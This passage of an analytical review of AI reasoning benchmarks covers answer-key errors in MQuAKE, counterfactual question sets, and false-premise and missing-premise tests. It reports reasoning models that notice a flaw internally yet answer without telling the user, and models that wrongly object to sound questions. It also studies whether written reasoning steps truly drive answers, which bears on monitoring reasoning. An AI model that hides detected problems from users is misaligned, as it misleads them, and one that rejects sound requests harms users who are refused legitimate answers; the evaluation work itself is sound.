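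Zhong, Wu and colleagues confirmed the findings and released a repaired subset of 3,000 items in September 2024. The subset resolves the contradictions between edited items. According to the audit, it still has 633 items with missing steps and 17 duplicates, and editing 1,000 items affects 1,591 unedited ones. It has 729 four-step items, down from 1,000.

### What changed when the methods ran again

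The auditors compared two memory methods, MeLLo and their own GWalk, on the old and new versions of the subset. They ran both with Vicuna-7B, a small model from 2023, editing 1,000 items and scoring all 3,000. GWalk stores edits as triples and looks them up by subject and relation instead of searching for a similar sentence.

| Method | Original subset | Creators' repaired subset | Auditors' repaired subset |
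|---|---|---|---|
| MeLLo | 14.4% | 14.1% | 14.6% |
| GWalk | 36.1% | 41.0% | 57.4% |

Correcting the answer key barely changed MeLLo's score, because MeLLo failed most questions anyway. GWalk gained 21 points, because it had been losing points for correct answers. Errors in a test can therefore hide the gap between a weak method and a strong one, and this problem gets worse as systems improve.

In another experiment, the auditors made the repairs one at a time and ran GWalk with Llama 3.1 8B, a newer small model. The scores again cover edited and unedited items.

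| Repair | 100 items edited | 1,000 items edited | 3,000 items edited |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.5% | 42.7% | 39.6% |
| Edits that alter other edited items | 46.8% | 53.3% | 71.4% |
| Edits that alter unedited items | 71.2% | 61.7% | 39.9% |
| Missing steps | 49.3% | 47.2% | 45.1% |
| All | 76.8% | 75.0% | 71.5% |

As expected from the counts, contradictions between edited items matter most when many items are edited, and interference with unedited items matters most when few are.

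The gains are larger than the counted conflicts would explain. With 100 items edited, only 14 conflict with another edit, so repairing those conflicts should add at most 14 points to the score on edited items. The reported gain is 32 points, from 38% to 70%. With 1,000 items edited, the gain is 33 points, although only 27% of the items conflict. Either the count misses many conflicts or the repaired version differs in some way the audit does not describe. The contradictions are real, but the table probably overstates how much of the improvement comes from removing them.

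Similarly, MeLLo's published score with Vicuna rose from 20.3% on the old subset to 38.7% on the creators' repaired one when each item's edits were applied separately. No edits can conflict in that setting, so some other difference must explain the rise, perhaps in the mix of questions or the way the test was run. Scores from the two versions are therefore not comparable, even where contradictions play no part.

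### Whether methods had fitted the test

The audit's evidence is weaker than its summary's claim that many methods overfit MQuAKE by exploiting its peculiarities. The auditors point out that two methods, RAE and GLAME, consult Wikidata, the source of the questions. A third, PokeMQA, trains part of its system on the 6,218 items outside the usual subset, which use the same 37 relations. In each case, they say an actual advantage "remains to be confirmed".

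The audit's results indicate that PokeMQA probably learned something specific to its training items. On the consistent set of 6,334 items, PokeMQA with Vicuna answered 31% of the edited training items correctly but only 3% of the edited test items. GWalk, which has no training stage, scored 62% on the training items and 45% on the test items. The test items are therefore evidently harder, but not by enough to explain PokeMQA's tenfold difference.

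That would still be different from fitting the errors in the answer key. Detecting such fitting would require running many methods on the old and repaired versions under the same conditions to see which do worse on the repaired one. The auditors made that comparison only for MeLLo and GWalk, and neither did worse.

The low scores of some other methods are also inconclusive. DeepEdit, for example, scored below 1% in the audit with both Vicuna and Mistral 7B. Wang, Chen and colleagues had reported 61% with GPT-3.5, applying one item's edits at a time. The auditors attribute DeepEdit's low scores to the small models, which often did not follow the format of the examples in the prompt.

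GWalk may also benefit from storing facts as triples, because the questions were built from triples. The auditors describe GWalk as free of tricks specific to MQuAKE, but they acknowledge that many facts do not fit this form. Their example is which actor in a Marvel film has a first and last name with the same initial.

### Which version newer papers use

Zhong, Wu and colleagues recommend their repaired subset, and the auditors recommend theirs, but a paper that cites only "MQuAKE" could have used any of several versions. In a January 2026 paper, He and colleagues use "a curated subset" of 599 two-step questions without naming the version it came from or mentioning the audit. This one example shows that the ambiguity persisted after the repairs, though not how common it is.

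The contradictions may not affect the results of He and colleagues, who study edits to a single fact. If they applied these edits one at a time, no two could conflict. Missing steps could still affect the results.

One illustration shows how easily edits can conflict. The question is which country has the world's tallest building. In the first item, an edit makes the Eiffel Tower the tallest, so the answer is France. In the second, the Burj Khalifa is still the tallest, but an edit moves it to Spain, so the answer is Spain. When both edits apply, the answer is France, and the second item's expected answer is wrong.

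All the models in these experiments date from 2024 or earlier, and many are much smaller than the leading models of December 2026. Their scores are of historical interest, but the errors in the answer key would lower a newer model's score just as much, or more if the model applied the edits more reliably.

### Valid items in an inconsistent set

The same thing can happen with the claim about the growing town. Suppose one item changes the 2020 population from 50,000 to 60,000 and asks how fast the town grew. The 2010 population is still 40,000, so the answer is 50%. Another item changes the 2010 population to 48,000 and leaves 2020 alone, so its answer is about 4%. Each is well-posed. If a tester puts both changes into one set of documents, the town grows from 48,000 to 60,000:

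(60,000 − 48,000) / 48,000 = 25%

A model that reads both documents correctly is now wrong on both items. Worse, 25% is also the real growth rate, so the tester would probably conclude that the model had ignored the documents and answered from memory.

Checking each item separately, however carefully, would not reveal this. Each answer relies on some facts that the item changes and others that it leaves alone, and every other item has to respect both. For a collection of triples, the condition is easy to state. Let Cᵢ be the chain that leads to the answer for item i, and let E be all the edits in force at the same time. The set is consistent if

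for every fact (s, r, o) in every Cᵢ, no edit in E gives s and r an object other than o

A program can check this by listing every edit under its subject and relation, then looking up each step of each chain. If the tester also scores unedited items, their chains have to pass the same check. The tester should repeat the check whenever the set of edits changes, because a collection that works for single edits may have conflicts when its edits are combined. RippleEdits, another collection of two-step questions, was designed for one edit at a time. When the auditors combined its edits, they had to resolve 23 direct conflicts and 124 cases of interference between items.

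The check catches only edits to exactly the same subject and relation. MQuAKE's relations include marriage. If one edit marries Ann to Bob and another marries Bob to Carol, the program finds no conflict because the subjects differ. RACE had the same difficulty with the actress who appeared in a film before she was born. To catch such cases, a tester has to write down which facts constrain each other, or keep each invented world inside its own prompt, as CRiT-QA does, so that facts from different items are never combined.

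## Replacing every fact in a chain with an invented one: CRiT-QA

A model that remembers the answer to a question does not have to reason to reach it. MuSiQue, a 2021 collection of multi-step questions, was designed to exclude questions that a model could answer without the accompanying passages. But *SynthWorlds* (Gu, Bhat and colleagues, 2025) points out that Llama 3.3 70B, a later open model, scores above 26 out of 100 on these questions with no passages at all.

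Yun, Kwon and Kim's *CRiT-QA* removes this advantage by replacing every answer in a MuSiQue chain with an invented one. Each question has its own passages, which avoids the conflicts between items in MQuAKE. The main doubt is about the items, because language models wrote them and the paper reports no human check.

### How MuSiQue builds a chain

Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2021), in *MuSiQue*, made about 25,000 questions by joining simpler ones. For example, they joined "Who was the first President of Namibia?" (Sam Nujoma) and "Who succeeded Sam Nujoma?" (Hifikepunye Pohamba) to make "Who succeeded the first President of Namibia?" The chains have two to four steps, and some branch.

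Joining two questions does not guarantee that a reader has to answer both. One question in HotpotQA asks about a famous satirical novel by the author of *Armageddon in Retrospect*. The reader is supposed to identify Kurt Vonnegut first, but can skip that step because the passages mention only one person known for a satirical novel.

Trivedi and colleagues explain why this matters more for longer chains. Suppose a model gets each step right with probability p, independently, and can guess the last step on its own with probability r. The shortcut then works better than reasoning whenever

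r > pᵏ

where k is the number of steps. If p is 0.9, a model that reasons gets 81% of two-step questions right but only 66% of four-step ones, while the shortcut works equally well for both.

To block the shortcut, they deleted the linking name from each second-step question and trained models to answer it anyway. They discarded the questions on which the models did too well and kept only 26.5%. They also gave each finished question 20 passages, most of them distractors.

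### From a real chain to an invented one

*CRiT-QA* uses a language model at every stage:

1. **Extract the chain.** The model turns the steps of a MuSiQue question into linked facts. Only the passages that support these facts remain.
2. **Invent new answers.** It replaces the answer to each step with an invented one and carries that answer forward to the next step. The question and the relations between the facts stay the same.
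3. **Rewrite the passages.** It rewrites the passages to fit the new chain, changing sentence structure as well as names, and gives the new final answer.
4. **Add distractors.** For a chain with N steps, it writes N misleading chains. The first leaves the correct chain at step 1, the second at step 2, and so on. Each wrong answer is of the same type as the right one, such as a person or a date, and each new fact gets a short passage.

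Here is how this might work for the question about Namibia, with names I made up:

| Chain | First step | Second step |
|---|---|---|
| Real | First President of Namibia: Sam Nujoma | Successor of Sam Nujoma: Hifikepunye Pohamba |
| Counterfactual | First President of Namibia: Tavo Merrin | Successor of Tavo Merrin: Ilka Dosten |
| Distractor 1 | First Prime Minister of Namibia: Joren Pell | Teacher of Joren Pell: Mara Quist |
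| Distractor 2 | First President of Namibia: Tavo Merrin | Biographer of Tavo Merrin: Oskar Venn |

The correct answer is now Ilka Dosten, and no model can know that from training.

Carrying names forward keeps a chain connected but does not make it plausible. One four-step MuSiQue question asks when Napoleon occupied the city where a certain woman's mother died. The city is Vienna and the year 1805. The counterfactual version needs a new city and a new year, but Napoleon stays, so the year should still fall within his career. The published rules include no such limits. An impossible year does less harm here than in RACE, because a reader can still copy it from the passage.

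### What the models scored

Yun and colleagues tested ten models, all from 2025 or earlier, and told them to answer using only the passages. They also tested two of the models under simpler conditions. Exact match (EM) is the percentage of answers that match the answer key word for word, and F1 gives partial credit for shared words.

| Evidence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, EM | Gemini 2.5 Pro, F1 | Qwen2.5-7B, EM | Qwen2.5-7B, F1 |
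|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real passages | 59.1 | 74.0 | 35.0 | 47.4 |
| Counterfactual passages | 50.9 | 62.0 | 24.8 | 31.2 |
| Counterfactual passages and distractors | 47.7 | 57.3 | 19.3 | 25.2 |
| No passages | 0.0 | 1.7 | 0.0 | 1.3 |

The zeros in the last row confirm that a model cannot get the final answer from memory, but they do not show that it needs every step once it has the passages.

The cost of the distractors is uncertain. The paper's main table gives Gemini 44.3, not 47.7, for what seems to be the same full test. The scores by chain length support the lower figure. MuSiQue's development set, the part on which Yun and colleagues ran their comparison, has 1,252 two-step questions, 760 three-step ones and 405 four-step ones. Weighting Gemini's scores by these numbers gives

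(1,252 × 44.89 + 760 × 45.13 + 405 × 40.74) / 2,417 = 44.27

If 44.3 is right, the distractors lowered Gemini's score by 6.6 points rather than 3.1. However, the score without distractors comes from the same table as the 47.7, and both may have been measured with some setting that the main test didn't use. Qwen's scores are consistent across all the tables.

The paper also doesn't test models on real passages with distractors. The MuSiQue score in the main table is for the supporting passages alone, while the full CRiT-QA score involves both invented facts and distractors. We therefore can't tell whether distractors lower scores more when the facts are invented.

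### Longer chains and more distractors

Most models did worse as the chains grew longer. These are exact-match scores on the full test:

| Model | Two steps | Three steps | Four steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.9 | 45.1 | 40.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 43.5 | 39.7 | 31.1 |
| GPT-4o | 43.8 | 36.7 | 31.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 22.8 | 17.0 | 12.8 |
| Llama 3 8B | 20.9 | 15.5 | 7.4 |

Chain length is only one of the things that change from column to column. A misleading chain that leaves the correct one at step 1 can add N new facts, one that leaves at step 2 can add N − 1, and so on. The number of distractor passages is therefore at most

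N + (N − 1) + … + 1 = N(N + 1) / 2

which is 3, 6 or 10 for two, three or four steps. Yun and colleagues intended the difficulty to increase in this way, but it means that the table can't separate the effect of length from that of distraction. Longer chains also have more rewritten passages, and so more chances of a rewriting error. The paper gives no scores by length for the original questions, which would show how much of the decline was there already.

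Gemini's scores fall surprisingly little as questions get longer. If all its wrong answers came from independent errors at each step, its 44.9% on two-step questions would imply 67% accuracy per step, and it would score about 30% on three-step questions and 20% on four-step ones. Its actual scores are far higher, so most of its losses must come from something that does not build up with each step. The explanation may be the wording of the final answer, or that Gemini can sometimes skip the earlier steps.

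The rule for writing distractors may make such skipping easier, because each distractor fact must have a relation that differs in meaning from the original. In my example, the distractors mention a teacher and a biographer, but only one passage mentions a successor. A reader can therefore answer "Who succeeded the first President of Namibia?" by finding that passage. A better distractor would name the successor of a different president, so that the reader has to know which president the question is about. The rule does have the advantage that a distractor is unlikely to create a second correct answer.

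### Remembered facts, unfamiliar facts and faulty items

Gemini's score fell by 8.2 points when the passages were made counterfactual. It may have answered from memory or had more difficulty using unfamiliar facts, or some of the rewritten items may be faulty.

The simplest way to detect answers from memory is to count how many wrong answers match the real-world answers. Yun and colleagues do not report this count, but Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) report it for a similar test in *MemoReason*. They took the introductions of 100 documents about well-known subjects, mostly from Wikipedia, wrote 12 questions about each, and made ten versions of every document with invented names, dates and numbers. Across nine models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, only 1% to 3% of the wrong answers to reasoning questions repeated the real answer. The share was 2% to 3% when only the numbers and dates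 were changed. If the same holds for CRiT-QA, answers from memory account for about one of the points Gemini lost.

The evidence on unfamiliar facts is mixed. In *MemoReason*, all nine models scored 6.5 to 8.1 points lower on reasoning questions whose answers had changed, which is close to Gemini's drop. But Gu and colleagues found no such drop. They built two matching collections of documents, one with real names and one with invented names, and wrote 1,200 multi-step questions for each. When given ten documents that included all the necessary ones, the models did as well or better with the invented names. Gu and colleagues suggest that remembered facts can interfere with reading.

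Another result makes the drop in *MemoReason* harder to interpret. Only three of the nine models did significantly worse on questions whose answers stay the same while all the names and numbers around them change. If unfamiliar text explained the whole drop, scores on these questions should have fallen too. A few errors may remain in the new answer keys, although people reviewed every document.

As for faulty items, suppose that a share e of the rewritten items is so flawed that no model gets credit for them, and that they would otherwise be of average difficulty. A model that scored s on the original questions then loses

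e × s

For Gemini, the drop is 8.2 = e × 59.1, so faulty items could explain all of it if they made up 14% of the test. That rate is realistic, as it is close to the 12% of items that were mislabelled when GPT-4o rewrote evidence for a fact-checking test. Tighidet and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 draft their questions and answers, and people had to correct almost half of them.

The same faulty items would account for only 4.9 of the 10.2 points Qwen lost, because Qwen got fewer of the original questions right. So about half of Qwen's drop probably reflects real difficulty with the changed passages, while Gemini's drop might not reflect any. Having people read 100 of the items would make these estimates much more precise.

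Strict marking is a weaker explanation for the drop. MuSiQue lists alternative forms of its answers, and the scoring in *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts any of them. Yun and colleagues mention no such lists for the invented answers, so a model could lose a point for leaving out a first name. But F1 would still give credit for the surname, so if strict marking had caused the drop, F1 should have fallen less than exact match. F1 fell more, by 12 points.

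Strict marking makes all the scores look worse than they are. Gemini's F1 of 74 with real passages is close to the 78 that people scored on a sample of MuSiQue questions, though the people had to find the evidence among 20 passages. Gemini's exact match was 59%, but it may have understood some of the other 41% of questions.

### New questions for rewritten passages: CofCA

*CofCA*, which Wu, Yang and colleagues released in 2024 and presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025, also starts with real passages but uses new questions. They had GPT-4 replace names and other key words in 300 Wikipedia passages, then translated the text into Chinese and back to change the wording. GPT-4 wrote a two-step, a three-step and a four-step question for each passage, with a sub-question for each step. People checked the passages and questions, and two reviewers agreed on 94% of a sample of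 300.

A new question can fit the rewritten passage better than an old one, but it has no matching question about the real facts. For comparison, Wu and colleagues used 300 questions from each of three existing collections. GPT-4 scored 53.1% on the two-step counterfactual questions, against 69.9% on HotpotQA and 57.3% on MuSiQue. The gap is about 17 points with HotpotQA but only 4 with MuSiQue, so it is weak evidence of how invented facts affect accuracy. Tighidet and colleagues make the same objection. CRiT-QA avoids this problem by keeping each question and changing only the passages.

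A smaller experiment in *CofCA* is more informative. Wu and colleagues rewrote another 300 passages, this time from HotpotQA, and tested six models after each stage. These are three of the results:

| Model | Original passages | Key words replaced | Also paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 78.4% | 71.6% | 68.2% |
| GPT-4 | 71.4% | 65.6% | 63.5% |
| GPT-3.5 | 64.6% | 60.7% | 57.9% |

The paraphrasing was not meant to change any facts, yet the six models' scores fell by another 1.8 to 3.4 points. Translation may have made some of the evidence less clear or changed the wording of an answer. The passages in CRiT-QA also have new sentence structures, so some of the drop there may have the same cause.

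The sub-questions show whether a model got the intermediate steps right, which CRiT-QA does not check. GPT-4 answered both sub-questions and the final question correctly in 36.3% of the two-step items. In another 8.0%, it got the final answer right but missed at least one sub-question. For GPT-3.5, the figures were 13.3% and 17.7%, so it missed a sub-question in more than half of the items where its final answer was correct. Wu and colleagues take this as a sign that the final scores are inflated. Strict marking could also explain some of these cases. They note that exact match marks "Messi" wrong if the key has "Lionel Messi", and it would also reject a correct intermediate answer that was worded differently from the key.

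### Chains of made-up words

*Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane, 2026) avoids rewriting errors by using no real text. Every fact has the form "The r of X is Y", where X and Y are made-up words. Here is an invented example: "The tutor of Blick is Tasmo. The rival of Tasmo is Fendle. The rival of Orvy is Quib." The answer to "Who is the rival of Blick's tutor?" is Fendle. If the first fact named Orvy instead of Tasmo, the answer would be Quib.

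CRiT-QA contains 50 questions of each length from two to six steps, 1,000 steps in total, and a changed version for each step. A program worked out the answers again from the finished text, and all 1,000 checks passed. No person or language model has to judge whether an answer is right.

Their aim was to find out whether the steps that a model writes down actually lead to its answer. Someone who monitors a model by reading its reasoning has to assume that they do. In the example, suppose the model writes "Step 1: Tasmo" and is about to continue. There are two ways to interfere:

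- **Edit the text.** Replace "Tasmo" with "Orvy" in the model's written reasoning and let it go on.
- **Replace the activations.** Leave the text alone, but change the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes each word. The new activations come from a run in which it wrote "Orvy".

Either way, if the model relies on the written step, its answer should change from Fendle to Quib. This test is stricter than checking whether the answer changes at all, because the new answer has to be Quib.

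For Qwen3-4B, a small open model, replacing the activations produced the predicted answer in 76.9% of cases, compared with 11.3% when the same activations went into a random position. Editing the text produced it in 88.2%. The gap between editing the text and replacing the activations was 20 points on two-step questions and 7 points on six-step ones. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane conclude that text editing, the usual method, overstates how much a model relies on its written steps.

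That conclusion depends on how well the second method works. Replacing the activations for the fact in the prompt, which the model certainly needs, changed the answer as predicted in only 83% of cases. The method therefore misses some real dependence, which may account for up to half of the average gap of 11 points. Editing the text also leaves a visible change that the model can read again later.

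The even smaller Qwen3-1.7B relied less on its written steps as the chains grew longer. Replacing activations produced the predicted answer in 68% of two-step cases but only 30% of six-step cases. For Qwen3-4B, the rate stayed between 75% and 79% at every length. These figures cover only questions that the model answered correctly and in the required format. Both models also belong to the same family.

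The test also suggests that following invented facts is not very hard in itself. Qwen3-4B gave a correct, properly formatted answer to 224 of the 250 questions, although it is smaller than the Qwen2.5 model that scored 25% on CRiT-QA's counterfactual passages. The comparison is loose because Qwen3-4B is newer and was prompted to write out each step. But the result makes it more likely that much of CRiT-QA's difficulty comes from its natural language, which has ambiguities and may contain errors.

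Making the answers certain also makes the test less realistic. Real evidence rarely consists of short sentences in a single form, and a reader often has to work out that two descriptions refer to the same person. Because the words are made up, the text also doesn't contradict any facts the model learned in training. A model that follows these chains perfectly might still ignore a document that gives a new population for a real town.

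*MemoReason* takes a middle course by keeping the original text and replacing names and numbers according to written rules. In one document, 14 casualties consist of 9 injured and 5 dead, so a rule requires the new counts of injured and dead to add up to the new total. Other rules keep events in order and ages within a normal human lifespan. However, Tighidet and colleagues estimate that checking and correcting their 100 documents took about 200 hours.

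## Questions that contain a false step: MultiHoax

Each question in *MultiHoax* (2025) rests on a false assumption, and a model should point out the error or decline to answer. In CRiT-QA, by contrast, a model has to accept the invented facts in its passages.

Here is an invented question of this kind: "Where was the wife of the composer of *Messiah* born?" George Frideric Handel composed *Messiah* and never married, so no place is correct. The wording doesn't reveal the problem, so a reader has to identify Handel before finding that he had no wife.

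A counterfactual version would begin: "Suppose that Handel had married Anna Weiss, who was born in Leipzig." The correct answer is then Leipzig, and replying that Handel was a bachelor would be a misreading of the task. Both versions involve a marriage that never took place, but the counterfactual presents it as a supposition, while the false-premise question presents it as fact.

### Writing and checking the questions

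MultiHoax has 700 questions about seven countries and ten subjects, based mainly on Wikipedia. The instructions for writing them describe a false premise as an assumption that makes a question "wrong and impossible to answer correctly". Many of the questions are bridge questions, in which an unnamed person or thing links the steps, as Handel does above. Others are intersection questions, in which the answer must meet two conditions.

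The researchers annotated the questions themselves, then divided them into three parts for a second review. In that review, another reviewer chose one of several labels for each question. It is often hard to show that a premise is false. For example, an encyclopedia article that doesn't mention a man's wife doesn't prove he had none, so a reviewer needs a source that rules it out.

The leading models of early 2025 often missed the false premises, whatever the country, subject or type of question. A model may not have learned that Handel was unmarried, or it may have learned this but fail to use it when the question doesn't name him. Also asking "Where was Handel's wife born?" would help to distinguish these two cases.

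A correct response can be misleading too. A model that replies "I don't know" may have spotted the error, or it may simply not remember where the wife was born. And since every question has a false premise, a model that objected to everything would get full marks. A fair test would include sound partners such as "Where was the wife of the composer of *The Magic Flute* born?" (Mozart's wife came from Zell im Wiesental.)

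### One question under three instructions

Suppose a tester asks about the composer of *Messiah* and supplies this passage: "Handel, who composed *Messiah*, married Anna Weiss. She was born in Leipzig." The correct response depends on the instruction.

| Instruction | Correct response |
|---|---|
| Treat the passage as true, even if it conflicts with what you know | Leipzig |
| Use the passage, but correct any errors in it | Handel never married |
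| If the passage conflicts with what you know, reply "conflict" | Conflict |

Without an instruction, any of the three is defensible, so a test that accepts only "Leipzig" partly measures whether the model predicts what the tester wants. Every counterfactual test has this problem, although an instruction to answer only from the passages, as in CRiT-QA, largely removes it.

In FaithEval, a 2024 test with nearly 5,000 questions, the correct response depends on the kind of passage the model is given. According to *aiXamine* (2025), a model should answer "unknown" if the passage lacks the answer and "conflict" if the passage is inconsistent. If the passage contradicts common knowledge, the model should follow the passage. According to *HalluLens* (2025), models often answered from common knowledge instead in this last case.

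*RefusalBench* (2025) judges each premise against the passage alone, which avoids conflicts between the passage and what a model learned in training. For example, a question asks why John stopped attending meetings, but according to the passage he never attended any.

A November 2026 test shows what can go wrong when the instructions leave the matter open. Islam, Ameen and Hamid (2026), in *The Logic Chain Breaking Point*, gave 16 open models chains of rules with made-up names and inserted a contradiction:

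X₀ → X₁ → X₂ → X₃ → X₄ → X₅

X₀ is true. X₂ is false. Is X₅ true?

The first two rules make X₂ true, which contradicts the statement that it is false. The answer key gives "Indeterminate". The seven models without special training in reasoning scored between 0% and 0.3%, and the nine reasoning models scored between 7.5% and 72.5%.

Islam and colleagues acknowledge that their prompt never told the models to use "Indeterminate" for contradictions. In classical logic, contradictory premises imply every statement, so "True" can at least be derived. The zeros are even harder to interpret because the correct answer is always "True" in the rest of the test, which consists of longer chains and chains with irrelevant rules. A model that always answered "True" would score 100% on those parts and 0% on the contradictions, and several models scored almost exactly that. These scores therefore can't show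 whether such a model overlooked the contradiction, or even whether it followed the chains.

### Noticing a contradiction and answering anyway

*Don't Take the Premise for Granted* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) compares how models handle flawed mathematics problems with and without an instruction to look for errors. It uses three versions of each of 1,200 problems: the original, a flawed version, and the flawed version with an instruction to check the premises. The flaws include contradictory facts and mistakes in a partly worked solution. A model gets credit only if it points out the flaw.

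| Model | Flaws pointed out without the instruction | With the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 40.5% | 68.8% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 38.2% | 77.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 36.2% | 69.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 19.6% | 67.7% |
| GPT-4o | 11.0% | 57.4% |
| o4-mini | 4.0% | 74.2% |

The o4-mini result is the most striking. The model could find most of the flaws, but it almost never mentioned them unless asked.

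However, the comparison lacks a fourth version that adds the instruction to the original problem. We therefore don't know how often o4-mini would have reported a flaw in a sound problem after being told to look for one. Some of the 70-point rise could come from the model reporting flaws more often, whether or not they exist.

DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning gives more direct evidence that a model can detect a flaw without reporting it. In one problem, a skein of yarn is 364 yards long, and Mariah uses a quarter of a skein while her grandmother uses half. The added flaw is a statement that Mariah used 182 yards, when a quarter of 364 is 91. DeepSeek-R1 noted the contradiction in its reasoning and checked the numbers repeatedly. It then ignored the fraction and answered 364 yards, without telling the user that the problem was inconsistent. Without the false statement, the answer would be 91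 + 182 = 273.

This flaw contradicts a value that the reader has to calculate. Li and colleagues found that models pointed out such flaws less often than direct contradictions, such as saying that 10% of a library's books are German and also that 20% are.

### Missing premises and reasoning models

A question can also be unanswerable because a fact is missing. Fan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking*, give a definition. Let F(P, Q) be the set of answers to question Q that follow from premises P. Removing a premise Pᵢ creates a missing-premise question if

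|F(P, Q)| = 1 and |F(P \ {Pᵢ}, Q)| ≠ 1

In one original problem, James runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week, so he covers 3 × 3 × 60 = 540 metres a week. If any of the three numbers is missing, the question no longer has a single answer.

Fan and colleagues removed a number from each of 582 problems in GSM8K, the collection on which GSM-Symbolic is based, and checked by hand that the altered problems were unsolvable. GPT-4o detected the missing information in 47% of them, with responses averaging 202 tokens. DeepSeek-R1 detected it in only 16.5%, although its responses averaged 3,246 tokens, compared with 1,226 on the intact problems. Its responses often raised the possibility early on that something was missing, but continued with guesses about what the user had meant.

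OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model, had the highest rate on these problems, at 56%. Comparing a model before and after further training is a fairer way to isolate the effect of reasoning. Qwen2.5-32B recognised 44% of the gaps, and s1.1, the same model with added training in reasoning, recognised 16%.

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) made this comparison on a larger scale, using 20 datasets that include questions with false premises, missing details or no known answer. Reasoning training lowered two models' rate of declining to answer unanswerable questions by an average of 24%. Giving s1.1 more room to reason made it more accurate on answerable questions but generally no better, and sometimes worse, at declining unanswerable ones. The reasoning often contained doubts that the final answer left out. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise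 concludes that reasoning models internally register that a problem is unsolvable but fail to tell the user.

Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that the training itself is responsible, because it rewards definite correct answers. That seems plausible, but the effect may depend on the kind of defect. In Li and colleagues' experiments, all three Qwen3 models pointed out more flaws with reasoning on than off, with the largest model going from 25% to 35%. Most of those flaws were contradictions or mistakes, which careful checking can expose. When a fact is missing, further reasoning gives a model more chances to invent one.

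### Results from 2026

*RPCBench* (Chen, Wu and Chang, 2026) tested newer models on 4,623 flawed requests for recommendations. In one, a user wants a book printed in type larger than 12 points, but the data contain no font sizes. The researchers did not tell the models to look for problems. Gemini 3.1 Pro pointed out 60.0% of the flaws, GPT-5.5 59.6% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 58.0%.

On average, the 11 models noticed the flaw in 77% of requests that relied on unavailable information, 63% of those that contained or ran into a contradiction, and only 10% of those that left out something necessary. The last figure is open to dispute, because a shop assistant who gets a vague request may reasonably suggest something and see how the customer reacts. If the instructions don't tell a model to ask for missing details, making a suggestion is not clearly a mistake.

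Chen and colleagues also sorted each of seven models' responses by the length of the reasoning and divided them into ten groups. Detection peaked in the seventh group, where the models noticed 84% of the flaws while reasoning but mentioned only 63% in their final answers. So these newer models still failed to report some of the flaws they noticed. In the group with the longest reasoning, only 18% of final answers identified the flaw, explained it correctly and handled it well. Difficult requests may cause both long reasoning and poor answers, so this doesn't prove that the extra reasoning did harm.

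Models differ much more on BullshitBench, a test of nonsensical questions. Arena, a site that compares AI models, reports that clear rejections ranged from 2% to 91% across 88 model configurations, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 at the top. In May 2026, petergpt's *BullshitBench v2* recorded that the chat version of GPT-5.5 clearly rejected 34 of 100 questions and partially challenged another 39. Yet GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 performed almost equally well on the recommendation requests. How often a model rejects absurd questions therefore appears to be a poor guide to whether it will notice that the data can't support an ordinary request.

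Models have become better at rejecting nonsense questions, at least. According to The Stack's *Claude is much better at calling bull on nonsense prompts*, every model tested before the third quarter of 2025 accepted such questions at least half the time.

### The cost of objecting to sound questions

A model that looks harder for false premises may also start to reject true ones, much as strict instructions made models reject supported claims. Wang, Shwartz and Gonen (2026), in *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About*, measured this effect on four collections of both sound and false-premise questions. Methods that did better on the false-premise questions usually did worse on the sound ones.

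Most real questions are sound. In a sample of 100 questions that people had put to chatbots, Wang and colleagues found false premises in about 13. They therefore combined a method's average scores on false-premise questions (V_F) and sound ones (V_T) as

0.13 × V_F + 0.87 × V_T

With these weights, a method that loses one point on sound questions has to gain 6.7 points on false-premise ones to break even. Answering the question with no special check scored best. The 13% is a rough estimate because it comes from a sample of 100, which is consistent with a true rate of about 8% to 21%. The formula also treats both kinds of mistake as equally serious, which may be wrong in medicine.

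The problem was mainly in the fact-checking step, where a model judges each assumption separately and tends to reject any it can't confirm. With web search, Gemini 3 Flash rejected 94% of the false assumptions in a collection built from Wikidata, but also 24% of the true ones. If it checked 1,000 questions that each made one assumption, and 130 of those assumptions were false, it would object correctly to about 122 questions and wrongly to about 206.

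The results were worse on *Cancer-Myth* (2025), whose false-premise questions are based on misconceptions, such as that everyone with colorectal cancer needs a colostomy bag for life. Gemini rejected 96% of the false assumptions but also 69% of the true ones. At that rate, it would object to about 600 of the 870 sound questions.

Small models can barely tell sound questions from ones with a false premise, even when asked directly. In *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026), Qwen2.5-7B rated the soundness of real questions from an online forum. Its ratings averaged 0.93 for sound questions and 0.84 for those with a false premise. Telling such a model to be more suspicious would make it wrongly flag many sound questions.

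Other studies found hardly any false alarms. The 11 models Chen and colleagues tested objected to only 0.55% of sound requests. In *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026), a model that runs on users' own devices made up answers to 69% of 110 false-premise questions but declined only 0.7% of 150 sound ones. These figures don't contradict Wang and colleagues' results, because neither comes from a procedure that has a model look for false assumptions and check them.

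Telling a model to be careful doesn't always make it much less accurate on questions that have a correct answer. *Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs* (2026) used medical multiple-choice questions, some of which had no correct option, and allowed models to abstain. The models still chose an option for about 70% of the questions without a correct one. A prompt that stressed safety reduced this to 48%, and most models lost little accuracy on the answerable questions. Grok 3 improved the most on the unanswerable questions, but it also became less accurate on the answerable ones.

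## What the cases share, where they differ and how to build a valid test

Each of the eight main tests changes something and then needs a new answer key. They differ in where the new answers come from and how carefully anyone checked them.

### The eight tests side by side

| Test | What changes | Source of the new answer | Check on the items | Share found valid | Instruction to the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
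| *NumPert* | Numbers in a claim | A rule for each kind of change | The researchers read the claims and discard bad ones | – | Use the evidence to answer "true" or "false" |
| *GSM-Symbolic* | Names, numbers and clauses in a word problem | A formula | A program checks every version, and people read ten per template | – | Solve step by step, after eight solved examples |
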